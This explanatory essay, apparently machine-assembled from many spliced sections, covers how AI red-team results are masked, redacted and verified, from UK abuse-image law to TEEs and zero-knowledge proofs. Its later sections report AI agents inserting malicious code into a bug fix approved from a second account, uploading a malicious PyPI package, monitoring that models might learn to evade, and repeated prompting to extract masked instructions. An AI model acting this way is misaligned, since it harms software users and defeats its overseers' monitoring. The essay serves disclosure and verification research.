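The method only works if someone has found the image before. UK police keep a database of abuse images found in their investigations, with millions of files. According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet on a new law, border officers can check a phone against this database in about 15 seconds. The government acknowledges that the scan misses images not yet in the database, such as newly made ones.

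AI image generators usually produce new images rather than altered copies of known ones, so the hashes usually have nothing to match. A tester therefore cannot use hash matching to show that an image model is safe. If none of 1,000 generated pictures matches the database, the model has probably not reproduced any known image, but all 1,000 could still be illegal.

The number of new images is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, up from just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* in International Business Times UK. In November 2026 the UK regulator Ofcom announced that it would require more services to use hash matching and some of them to add automated tools for detecting unknown material. The rules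 should take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them.

### Evidence that is illegal to keep

Testers can usually lock away a transcript containing dangerous instructions and show it to a few experts, but they may have no lawful way to do the same with a model's image of child sexual abuse. Making, possessing or distributing such images, including AI-generated ones, is illegal in the UK, according to a UK government factsheet. A tester may commit one offence when the model generates the image, another by saving it and a third by sending it to the model's developer.

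A hash commitment doesn't solve this problem. The tester could publish the picture's hash and delete the file, but then nobody could check which picture the hash came from. To open the commitment later, the tester would have to keep the picture.

Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, because possession can be an offence whatever the reason. Of the 12 systems for reporting AI flaws that they surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material in its reporting form. Google's programme for security flaws sends researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

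FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, can pass one report to many developers and agencies, so one careless attachment could send an illegal image to all of them. During the consultation, child-safety experts warned about spreading such material by accident. The form therefore begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first two ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The third asks whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If the answer to the third is yes, the form does not accept the report and tells the person which authorities to contact.

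This check keeps illegal images out of the reporting system, but the tester may already have broken the law before seeing the question. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance doesn't resolve difficult questions about researchers' liability. The model's developer may also learn of the flaw later than it would through the normal form, or not at all if the authorities don't pass the report on.

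### Authorised testing in the UK

These laws have also kept companies from checking their own models. A UK government policy paper on the proposed reform said companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" when they tested whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. As a result, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or confirm that a fix worked.

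In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* said that ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the testers could then examine a model before its release instead of waiting for illegal images to appear online.

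Parliament included the proposal in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April. Section 111, in force since 29 June, lets the responsible minister, the Secretary of State, create the defence through regulations. The existing offences apply in full to a tester until those regulations are in place and the minister has then authorised that tester.

The regulations can protect both tests of whether someone has built or adapted a system to produce prohibited material and tests of whether an ordinary system can produce it. The Act lists the offences to which the defence may apply, including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and sharing intimate images. It has separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. All the offences are in UK law, so a tester who works with a laboratory abroad would still have to check the law there.

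The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model built or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The official legislation website lists this offence as not yet in force. There are defences, for instance for a person who had no reason to suspect what the model was, or who received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither would help a researcher who deliberately obtained such a model to study it. Another defence covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a private researcher could not be sure that a court would count a safety test as such an act. The future testing defence can apply to this offence too.

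The Act could also affect written reports. It is already illegal to possess a document containing guidance on sexually abusing children, and the Act extends this to guidance on creating abuse images, although the extension is not yet in force either. The wider offence might cover a jailbreak prompt that makes an image model produce such pictures, with notes on how to use it. If so, keeping the prompt would be no safer legally for a tester than keeping the picture, and the report could contain little beyond the model's name, the test conditions and the score. This offence is on the list of those that the testing defence may cover.

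The regulations will have to settle what an authorised tester may do with the results. An earlier draft of the power mentioned keeping information from tests. Section 111 instead refers to activities "in connection with" testing, which could include storing an image or showing it to the developer, if the regulations and the tester's conditions allow it. According to a UK Parliament memorandum, the government left these details to regulations because the rules need to be precise and easy to update. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable with a fine.

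The government also planned for a group of experts in AI and child safety to oversee the work. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), the group would aim to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and support researchers whom the material might distress.

Under this arrangement the government decides who may produce the evidence and on what terms. Other researchers would need their own authorisation to repeat a published test, so most readers would have to take the reported score on trust. Volunteers who come across such an image by accident could not use the defence, which covers only testers the minister has authorised.

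## Masking the dangerous parts of a transcript

Unlike an illegal image, a transcript with dangerous instructions is usually lawful to keep, and a tester can often publish most of it. In the conversation with Model M, only message 6 ("Set the blue dial to 7 and wait 12 minutes") contains the instruction, so the tester can mask it and print the other seven messages. Masking more of a transcript leaves less for other people to check, but if the tester masks too little, a careful reader can work out the hidden text.

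### Four degrees of masking

The tester can replace single words, replace the whole step with a label, summarise the conversation or publish only a score. The table shows what each option lets different readers check, assuming the transcript is genuine.

| What the tester publishes | Lay reader | Expert on the machine | Developer of Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Set the blue [part] to [number] and wait [number] minutes" | Model M complied and gave exact figures | The machine does start with a setting and a wait | Its logs contain this sentence |
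| "[specific operating step]", with the other messages in full | Model M refused once, then answered | The questions called for a dangerous answer | Its logs contain this conversation |
| "After one refusal, Model M explained how to start the machine" | Nothing | Nothing | A new run gives a similar answer, if the tester sends the prompts |
| "Model M complied in 9 of 50 runs" | How Model M compares with models tested in the same way | Nothing about whether the answers were right | New runs give a similar rate, if the tester sends the prompts |

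Labels are easy to abuse. The tester could put "[specific operating step]" over a vague reply such as "Turn the blue dial until it feels right", and no reader would notice. A summary hides even more, because it also removes the tester's messages. If the tester had supplied the answer in message 5, readers of the summary would not know.

A score is usually the safest of the four to publish, but readers cannot tell from "9 of 50" whether the nine answers were correct or the tester counted every reply that wasn't a refusal.

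If the report includes the prompts and test conditions, the developer's staff can find or repeat the conversation and read the masked words themselves. A score with full test conditions but no transcript may help them more than a lightly masked transcript that doesn't name the model version.

### Who decides what to mask

The tester usually decides first what to mask, and may not know the subject well enough to choose correctly. For example, someone who has never seen a machine might mask its dial setting but leave in the waiting time, when the waiting time is the part other people have failed to work out. An expert can correct this, but only after reading the unmasked transcript. If the developer hired the tester, the contract may give the developer the final decision, which would also let it cut whatever makes the model look bad.

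A rule about information works better than a list of forbidden words. *RedacBench* (2026), a test set for automatic redaction, contains 514 texts, 187 written security policies and 8,053 propositions, which are single statements drawn from the texts. For the imaginary machine, a policy might forbid publishing anything a person needs to know to start it. Message 6 contains at least four statements: the machine has a blue dial, the right setting is 7, starting it involves a wait, and the wait lasts 12 minutes. The policy covers all of them except perhaps the first. It also covers the hint about the wait in message 8, which a tester who only searched for forbidden words would probably miss.

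Testers with thousands of transcripts need software to mask them, and it can mask too much or too little. A rule that removes every number would hide the 7 and the 12 but miss "seven" and "a dozen minutes". It would also remove the date, the model's version and the number of runs, which readers need. *PRvL* (2025), a study of how well language models redact personal data, calls simple rules fast but extremely limited, because redaction requires an understanding of context. It also says that programs trained to recognise names, places and organisations work only on the kind of text they were trained on. Such a program would mask the tester's name but not the dial setting.

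People make masking mistakes too. *PRvL* cites a 2010 data breach at Legal Aid that exposed clients' details. A common mistake is to draw a black box over words in a PDF, which often leaves the text underneath, where anyone can copy it.

The choice of placeholder also matters. *Redakto* (2026) describes a program that removes personal data from a text before someone sends it to a chatbot. The paper compares several kinds of masking, including descriptive labels and random masking, on how well each protects privacy and how useful the text remains. In message 6, "[waiting time]" would keep the sentence readable, while a random string would reveal less to an attacker.

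### How readers work out the missing words

An attacker starts with the text around the gap. With ten dial settings and waits of 1 to 60 minutes, message 6 has 600 possible versions. If the placeholder for the wait is as wide as the original number, it reveals that the wait has two digits, which rules out 90 versions. Someone who knows similar machines may be able to guess the rest, and could confirm the guess if a hash of the full text were published without a secret value.

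Several reports read together can also reveal what each one leaves out. Suppose one tester writes that the right setting is in the upper half of a dial numbered 1 to 10, which leaves 6 to 10. Another mentions that the dial only stops at odd numbers, and a third warns that 9 breaks the machine. Only 7 fits all three statements, although no tester disclosed it and they may not know of each other's work.

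Privacy researchers have studied this problem for years. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which proposes a way to hide personal data from chatbots, cites Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together can identify 87% of the US population. It also cites Narayanan and Shmatikov, who used public information to identify people in supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings.

Named instruments, sequences of methods and unusual combinations of experiments could lead an attacker to a paper that describes the masked step. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model fills the gaps in a masked transcript with safer wording. Its instructions forbid the model to restore these details, because someone could search the web for them and find the person or their paper.

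Masking only the model's replies does not protect them if the prompts are visible and the model still answers them. A reader can send messages 1, 3 and 5 to Model M repeatedly until it gives a full reply. At a success rate of 18%, ten attempts give an 86% chance of at least one full reply (1 − 0.82^10), and the masked transcript helps the reader recognise it. The tester therefore needs to mask the prompts too until the developer has fixed the flaw, although readers then cannot see whether the tester suggested the answer.

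### How much language models can recover

Language models can also try to recover masked text. *SurrogateShield* tested this by removing personal data from messages and explicitly instructing Claude to recover the original values. Some messages had visible placeholders where the data had been, and others had surrogates, which are realistic but false values. Claude recovered 1.53% of the values behind placeholders and, in a trial of 100 queries, none of those behind surrogates. The paper attributes this difference to placeholders showing a model where to look. However, the trial was small, and 1.53% could mean as few as 2 values out of 131, so the difference may be due to chance.

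The low recovery rate is also weak evidence that masked instructions are safe. A model usually can't recover a stranger's phone number, but it may be able to recover a technical step from its training data or the surrounding steps.

Surrogates would cause trouble in a test report. If the tester changed the 7 to a 4 without saying so, the report would be false, and an expert would conclude that Model M got the setting wrong. If the tester announced which numbers were false, readers would again know where the gaps were.

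A tester can try to recover the masked passages before publishing the transcript. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) masks texts about companies and then asks a language model to guess the company, its industry and the date. It accepts a masked text if the model identifies neither the company nor the date, and otherwise processes it further. For message 6, the tester could ask a model that hasn't seen the original to fill in the gaps, and mask more if it succeeds.

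If a model fails to guess the masked text, the masking may still be unsafe. The model's safeguards may have blocked a correct answer, or a newer model may guess correctly next year, when it is too late to withdraw the published transcript. The tester should run the model on their own computer, since using a company's online service would share the transcript with that company.

### Summaries and scores in company reports

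Developers describe a new model and its test results in a system card. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its models. For biological weapons, both rely on summaries and scores. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) lists the evidence in the August 2026 report, some of which also appeared in the system card for Mythos 5. The evidence includes the models' performance on typical biological tasks, comparisons with experts, the experts' own impressions, and trials that measure how much better people do with a model's help. One study cited in the report put that improvement at 1.42 times. This figure shows the size of the effect without revealing what kind of help the model gave.

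The August report also describes how Anthropic's biological filters failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a Claude model later searched these conversations for the company and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but "a handful" of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. An outsider can check that the numbers add up, but would need to read that handful to judge whether Anthropic was right about them.

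Summaries of cyber tests can be more informative. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change. A programmer can tell from this description what kind of attack it was and how serious it could have been, without seeing the code. Anthropic raised its risk rating mainly because of these tests, although it had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

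Even a direct quotation can be attributed to the wrong model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and a day later removed a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who has only the quotation cannot notice such a mistake.

### Outside checks on redactions

Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before publication. In a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, Anthropic (2025) said it did this when a passage might directly help people misuse a model or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The company let its technical staff and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read the full version and comment on the cuts.

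Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the generations differ and how far its internal research had got. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged these cuts by four criteria:

- the nature and extent of what Anthropic had removed
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
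- whether any missing passage mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report

METR found the balance reasonable. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could be fairly confident that the rest of the text was complete.

METR recommended one change, a summary to replace Anthropic's redacted explanation of how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between certain models. In the final version, Anthropic mentions that it gave METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Claude Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differs from it, but leaves out both the estimate and the details. METR relied partly on the redacted information when it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.1 was low, so the public cannot fully check that conclusion.

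The next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five cuts. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR would have labelled the public-safety cut as protecting operational security too, and thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR still accepted all five cuts, because publishing them would have had downsides for Anthropic and told the public little more about the risk.

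Sometimes a redaction hides even the subject of the removed text. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). Its position is the only clue to its subject, which may also be security.

### The Risk Report of August 2026

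Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* acknowledges that there are simple ways to switch this monitoring off, but only the unredacted version describes them. It says the company wanted to keep the details out of search indexes and training data. One concern is that future AI models could learn from a public report how to avoid the monitoring.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could guess what it had left out. According to thezvi, it asked several of them, including Mythos 5, to name the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, and none mentioned the ones it was withholding. This is some evidence that leaving them out works, but a model that intended to evade the monitoring would have a reason not to mention a weakness it had found.

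The report also lists ten measures that protect the model weights, such as hardware security keys and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic removed the caveats on six of them without saying which, so a reader has to assume a 60% chance that any given measure is missing an important qualification.

Anthropic also removed one incident completely, and an instance of Mythos 5 objected. Anthropic had asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and its review took 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that the model considered the missing incident one of the most informative about alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. It argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair,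 but still left the incident out.

Claude noted its own conflict of interest, and a review by the developer's own model is not an outside check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the report, but The Next Web and thezvi both pointed out that it had not. Before the report came out, though, a staff member from METR, an outside organization, spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways around the monitoring and found several new ones, none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about.

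### Danger or embarrassment

Readers cannot tell whether a cut hides something dangerous or embarrassing, and the company making the cut may want to hide both. The August report gives some reason to trust Anthropic to make cuts honestly, because it contains a lot that a company protecting its reputation would have removed. Anthropic disclosed the eleven months without biological filters and lowered its confidence in its February report. It also published how little of its internal traffic it monitors. It checked only 0.2% of the traffic in which the cyber incidents behind the higher risk rating occurred.

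Anthropic calls the failures it describes a "representative sample". thezvi welcomed the report overall but worried that there might be many more failures, or that the redacted incident might be worse than the published ones.

A member of the US Congress made a similar complaint about tests in which Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which prompts it had given the models, what the models' reasoning showed, and how one model had tried to obtain money.

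In one case, Anthropic did publish a transcript. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in the model's environment that it was on the real internet. A summary that mentioned only the model's stated belief would have made the incident look like an honest mistake, whereas the transcript lets other researchers judge for themselves whether it was one.

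When a text is too dangerous to publish in full, the author can state a specific reason beside each cut and ask an outsider to compare the redacted version with the original. METR's reviews suggest that this helps, since METR disputed the wording of some labels and got Anthropic to mention what kind of evidence it had left out of one passage. A tester could do the same on a small scale by giving a reason for each placeholder in message 6, such as "number needed to start the machine", and asking an expert who has read the original to confirm that the reasons are accurate.

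So far, such reviews depend on the company's cooperation. In its April 2026 update on the risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to ask every reviewer of the full text whether the redactions were appropriate. But as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current safety policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" public external review.

A review of the redactions also cannot cover information the company never put in the report. While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR learned in private correspondence that an automated check of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. It also learned that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had flaws, and that the published score was probably too high. Neither fact was in the report, so no redaction mark showed that something was missing. METR included both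 in its own review.

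## Showing that the model really produced the transcript

An expert who compares a masked transcript with the full version can confirm that the tester masked the right words, but not that Model M produced the transcript. A text file can't show this, even with a hash commitment, because the tester may have invented the text. A screenshot is hardly better, because common browsers let users edit a page's text before capturing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, makes the same point about a borrower who sends a lender a screenshot of a credit report.

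A forger may only need to change one number in a genuine transcript or present another model's answer as Model M's.

### Checking the developer's logs

The simplest check is for the developer to look up the conversation in its own records. APIs commonly attach a request ID to each reply. If the tester includes these IDs in the report, the developer doesn't have to search by date and account.

The developer should look up all four of Model M's replies, not just message 6. Programs that use a model usually send the whole conversation so far with each new request. A tester could therefore write the refusal in message 4 themselves, include it in the history and receive a genuine message 6. The log entry for message 6 would look complete, and only the missing entry for message 4 would show that the tester had made up the refusal.

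A log check can convince the developer, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result, and the developer may prefer to deny an embarrassing transcript. The log may also have been deleted or never kept. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) mentions "zero-logging protocols" as a long-standing way to keep outside testers' prompts confidential. The developer would have no log of a test run under such a protocol.

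A developer could let others check its denials by publishing the root of a hash tree over each day's log and giving users the secrets and sibling hashes for their own entries. A tester could then prove that a conversation was in the log even after the developer had deleted it.

### Running the prompts again

A trusted outsider, such as a government institute, can send the prompts to Model M again without the developer's help, but the outsider then holds the working prompts, including any jailbreak. A successful rerun shows that Model M gives such answers, but doesn't prove that it gave this one to the tester. Whether Model M gives such answers matters more to most readers, since the danger is real even if the tester invented the original transcript.

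One rerun is not enough, because the same prompt can produce different replies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even if the operator fixes the random choices, replies can differ because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large models add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change between machines or even between runs on the same machine. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and Guo and colleagues point out that the rest of the reply may then be completely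 different.

The tester and the reviewer should therefore compare success rates, each with an interval that shows how much chance could have affected it. The Wilson interval is a standard choice. For a success rate p in n runs, it is:

```
p + z²/2n  ±  z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
----------------------------------------
               1 + z²/n
```

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, and about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the model's true rate. The tester's 9 successes in 50 conversations give a rate of 18% and an interval from 10% to 31%. With 90 successes in 500 conversations, the rate would be the same but the interval would be narrower, from 15% to 22%. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same throughout.

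Suppose the reviewer also runs the prompts 50 times and gets the dial setting in 5 conversations, a rate of 10% with an interval from 4% to 21%. This doesn't contradict the tester's result, because a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the true rate was the same both times.

If the reviewer gets no successes, chance is a poor explanation. Even at a true rate of 10%, the bottom of the tester's interval, 50 failures in a row would happen only about 0.5% of the time. The tester may have made up the result, the developer may have changed the model or its filters, or the reviewer may have used different settings. The rerun can't show which of these happened, so it should take place as soon as possible, on the exact version the tester used, and before the developer blocks the prompts.

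Reruns work best for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The reviewer can check the file's hash and repeat the test with the same settings, even years later. The hash also shows whether the tester secretly retrained the model to give the dangerous answer.

### Signed replies and notarised web sessions

A developer could digitally sign every reply, using a secret key to calculate the signature from the prompt, the reply, the model version and the time. Only someone with the secret key could produce the signature, but anyone could check it with the matching public key. The tester could then prove where message 6 came from even after the log was gone. Readers would still have to trust the developer to name the right model and protect its key. A developer also has a commercial reason not to offer signatures, because it could not then deny that its model produced an embarrassing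 reply.

TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites, doesn't provide such a signature. The browser and the website share the key used to detect tampering, so a tester who has this key can forge a reply that passes the tampering check. Allen and colleagues describe an extension called TLS-N that would add signatures, but every website would have to adopt it.

Notarised web sessions avoid this by withholding the complete key from the tester. In the DECO protocol, the tester's computer and a notary set up the connection together, and each holds only part of the key. The connection looks ordinary to the website. The tester sends message 5 and commits to the encrypted reply, and can later prove what the reply contained or reveal only part of it. TLSNotary, software from the Ethereum Foundation, works this way.

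DECO also has a faster mode in which the tester's traffic passes through the notary. Allen and colleagues advise against this mode when the stakes are high, because an attacker may be able to cheat by rerouting internet traffic. Another system, Town Crier, uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer that the machine's operator cannot look into or alter as long as the hardware's protections work. The TEE fetches the page itself and signs what it received.

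| Method | Must the developer change its service? | Who could forge a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer signs replies | Yes | The developer, or a thief with its key |
| Notary holds part of the session key | No | The tester and the notary together |
| Traffic passes through the notary | No | The tester and the notary together, or a tester who can reroute traffic |
| TEE fetches the page | No | The TEE's manufacturer, or anyone who breaks the TEE |

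Several companies already sell notarised sessions. Allen and colleagues consider DECO's two modes suitable for fairly simple statements, such as a person's age or a credit score above 700. The statement "This website sent the words 'Set the blue dial to 7'" is equally simple. But a notarised session only proves what the website sent, so it would not reveal whether the developer had run a cheaper model behind a page labelled "Model M".

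### Trusted execution environments

To prove which model wrote a reply, someone has to check what is running on the server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can do this without exposing the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use TEEs to protect fingerprints and face data, and that cloud companies rent out larger ones.

A TEE proves what it is running through attestation. The chip hashes the software when it starts and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the hardware. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists what the person checking this statement has to confirm:

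- the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer
- the hash matches the software that the checker has approved
- the statement includes a random number that the checker has just sent, so it can't be an old one

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs to run safety tests when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. The auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, because the developer could prepare the model for them. Their protocol runs as follows:

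1. A TEE starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret. It attests to both the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check this attestation. The developer uses the public key to encrypt the model, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the test program and the questions. Only the TEE can decrypt them.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops the model or the test program from interfering with the rest of the system.
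4. The test program produces a single overall result.
5. The TEE publishes the result in a public log, with an attestation that binds it to the hashes of the model and the test, and then shuts down.

Anyone can now check that this test gave this result when run on this model. To connect the model's hash with the name "Model M", readers still need the developer to publish the hash of the model it offers to customers.

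This arrangement suits dangerous tests because the hazardous output never has to leave the TEE. However, nobody can read the answers afterwards to check whether the program marked them correctly. To allow that check, the auditor could have the program encrypt the full transcripts for a chosen reviewer.

The paper also describes a protocol for ordinary conversations. The user checks the TEE's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The TEE runs a model only if its hash matches the audited model's. It returns the reply with a new attestation that binds the model, the prompt, the reply and the earlier audit result. If Model M ran on such a service, the tester could prove to a regulator that this model answered message 5 with message 6 despite a good audit score.

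The tester should not publish this attestation beside a masked transcript. If the attestation contains the reply in plain text, it reveals what the transcript masks. If it contains only a hash with no secret value, the guessing attack works, because a reader can fill in the masked words with guesses and check each version against the hash.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors (CPUs). They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and compressed it to 4 bits per number to make it fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

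| | TEE on a CPU | CPU without a TEE | GPU without a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers (general knowledge) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that the TEE multiplies the cost by 2.2 and that using a CPU instead of a GPU multiplies it by 21.7, so the attested test cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary GPU run. A small test would still be affordable. Fifty conversations with 400 tokens of output each would cost about $1.16 and take three hours.

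The limit on model size matters more. The GPU ran the model without the 4-bit compression, which probably explains part of its higher score on general knowledge. A dangerous-knowledge test on a compressed model could therefore make the original look safer than it is. The protocol optionally has a TEE attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. The toxicity scores don't show it either, because a rate of 2.4% in 500 replies has a confidence interval from 1.4% to 4.1%, which includes all three results.

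### Attested tests on GPUs

GPUs with their own protected mode have removed most of the overhead. Nvidia made this mode generally available on its H100 chip in June 2024. Allen and colleagues report that it slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one by almost nothing. Guo and colleagues, however, cite about 20% for the same chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the overhead on the newer H200 as negligible.

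Large models need several GPUs at once, but early versions of the protected mode worked on only one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still called this the central limitation in April. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a newer system that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so the model and the conversation stay protected as they move between them.

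The first trials of such tests used public material. In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on private data. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how they tested GPT-2, an open model standing in for Anthropic's own, on biology questions inside a protected H100. GPT-2 is far too weak to be dangerous, so the trial only showed that the procedure worked.

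In August 2026 Google announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts on the model. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or replies.

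This also affects who controls disclosure. In an ordinary test over the internet, the developer may see a dangerous reply before the tester has decided what to do with it. In the double-blind test, Google could learn of a dangerous reply only from the testers. They could keep it confidential, but Google couldn't fix the problem until they shared it.

The test ran in Google's cloud, so the company whose model was being tested also controlled the building that held the chips. A TEE protects well against an operator who controls only the software, but much less well against one who can open the machine.

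So far, few services offer attested replies to ordinary users. Allen and colleagues list several smaller providers that run models in TEEs, and a preview version from Microsoft's Azure. Anthropic has published research on a system that would make a user's data readable only by servers that can prove they are trustworthy.

### Attacks on TEEs

Researchers have broken TEEs repeatedly. One attack, ÆPIC Leak, exploited a flaw in Intel processors that left old data readable. It let an attacker extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations without physical access to the machine. With a forged attestation, a tester could make any text look like Model M's output.

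Another attack, TEE.Fail, taps the connection between the processor and its memory, which requires physical access. Intel's first TEEs protected their memory with checks that did not scale to large servers, so the newer server chips use simpler encryption in which the same data produces the same ciphertext. TEE.Fail exploits this. Intel documents the trade-off, and TEEs are not designed to stop physical attacks, so their users also have to trust the data centre.

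Manufacturers can fix many of the flaws that attackers can exploit through software. An attestation covers the chip's firmware as well as the program, so a checker can reject any machine that hasn't installed the fix. This doesn't help with attestations made before anyone knew about the flaw, which may be genuine or forged.

Users also have to trust the manufacturer, which could sign false attestations or help a spy agency do so. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from different companies, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But each extra TEE receives a copy of the secret material, and a flaw in any of them could leak it. For hazardous output, the added risk of a leak may outweigh the benefit of having several attestations.

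In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and judged none of them adequate when the operator is a highly capable state. A TEE offers good evidence in a dispute between a company and an outside tester, but much weaker evidence if a government with access to the hardware wants to deceive people.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. When Model M answers message 5, the developer computes a proof that the committed weights produce this reply from this prompt. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

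The proof can also hide the reply and show only that it meets some condition, such as matching an answer key that experts have committed to. Developers could use such a proof to support their reported hashmark scores.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that adds up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. If each of the ten words in message 6 is one token, the proof would take up to two and a half hours. A reply of 500 tokens could take five days, and the largest models are many times bigger. Newer software such as DeepProve is more practical, but Allen and colleagues still regard it as early-stage.

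Most of these systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, which is easier to prove. The proven model can therefore give slightly different results from the one customers use. Only the developer has a private model's weights, so a tester cannot produce the proof without the developer's cooperation.

### Checking a sample of replies

Proving every reply takes far too much computation, so IMMACULATE, the random-sampling scheme by Guo and colleagues, uses test queries that look like ordinary ones. The auditor requests proofs for only the replies to those queries, after receiving them.

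IMMACULATE also allows for the rounding differences that make exact reruns fail. While generating a reply, the server records and commits to the scores from which it chose each token. The proof then runs a full-precision version of the model on the same tokens and measures how far its scores differ from the recorded ones. Rounding alone causes small differences, much smaller than those caused by using a different model.

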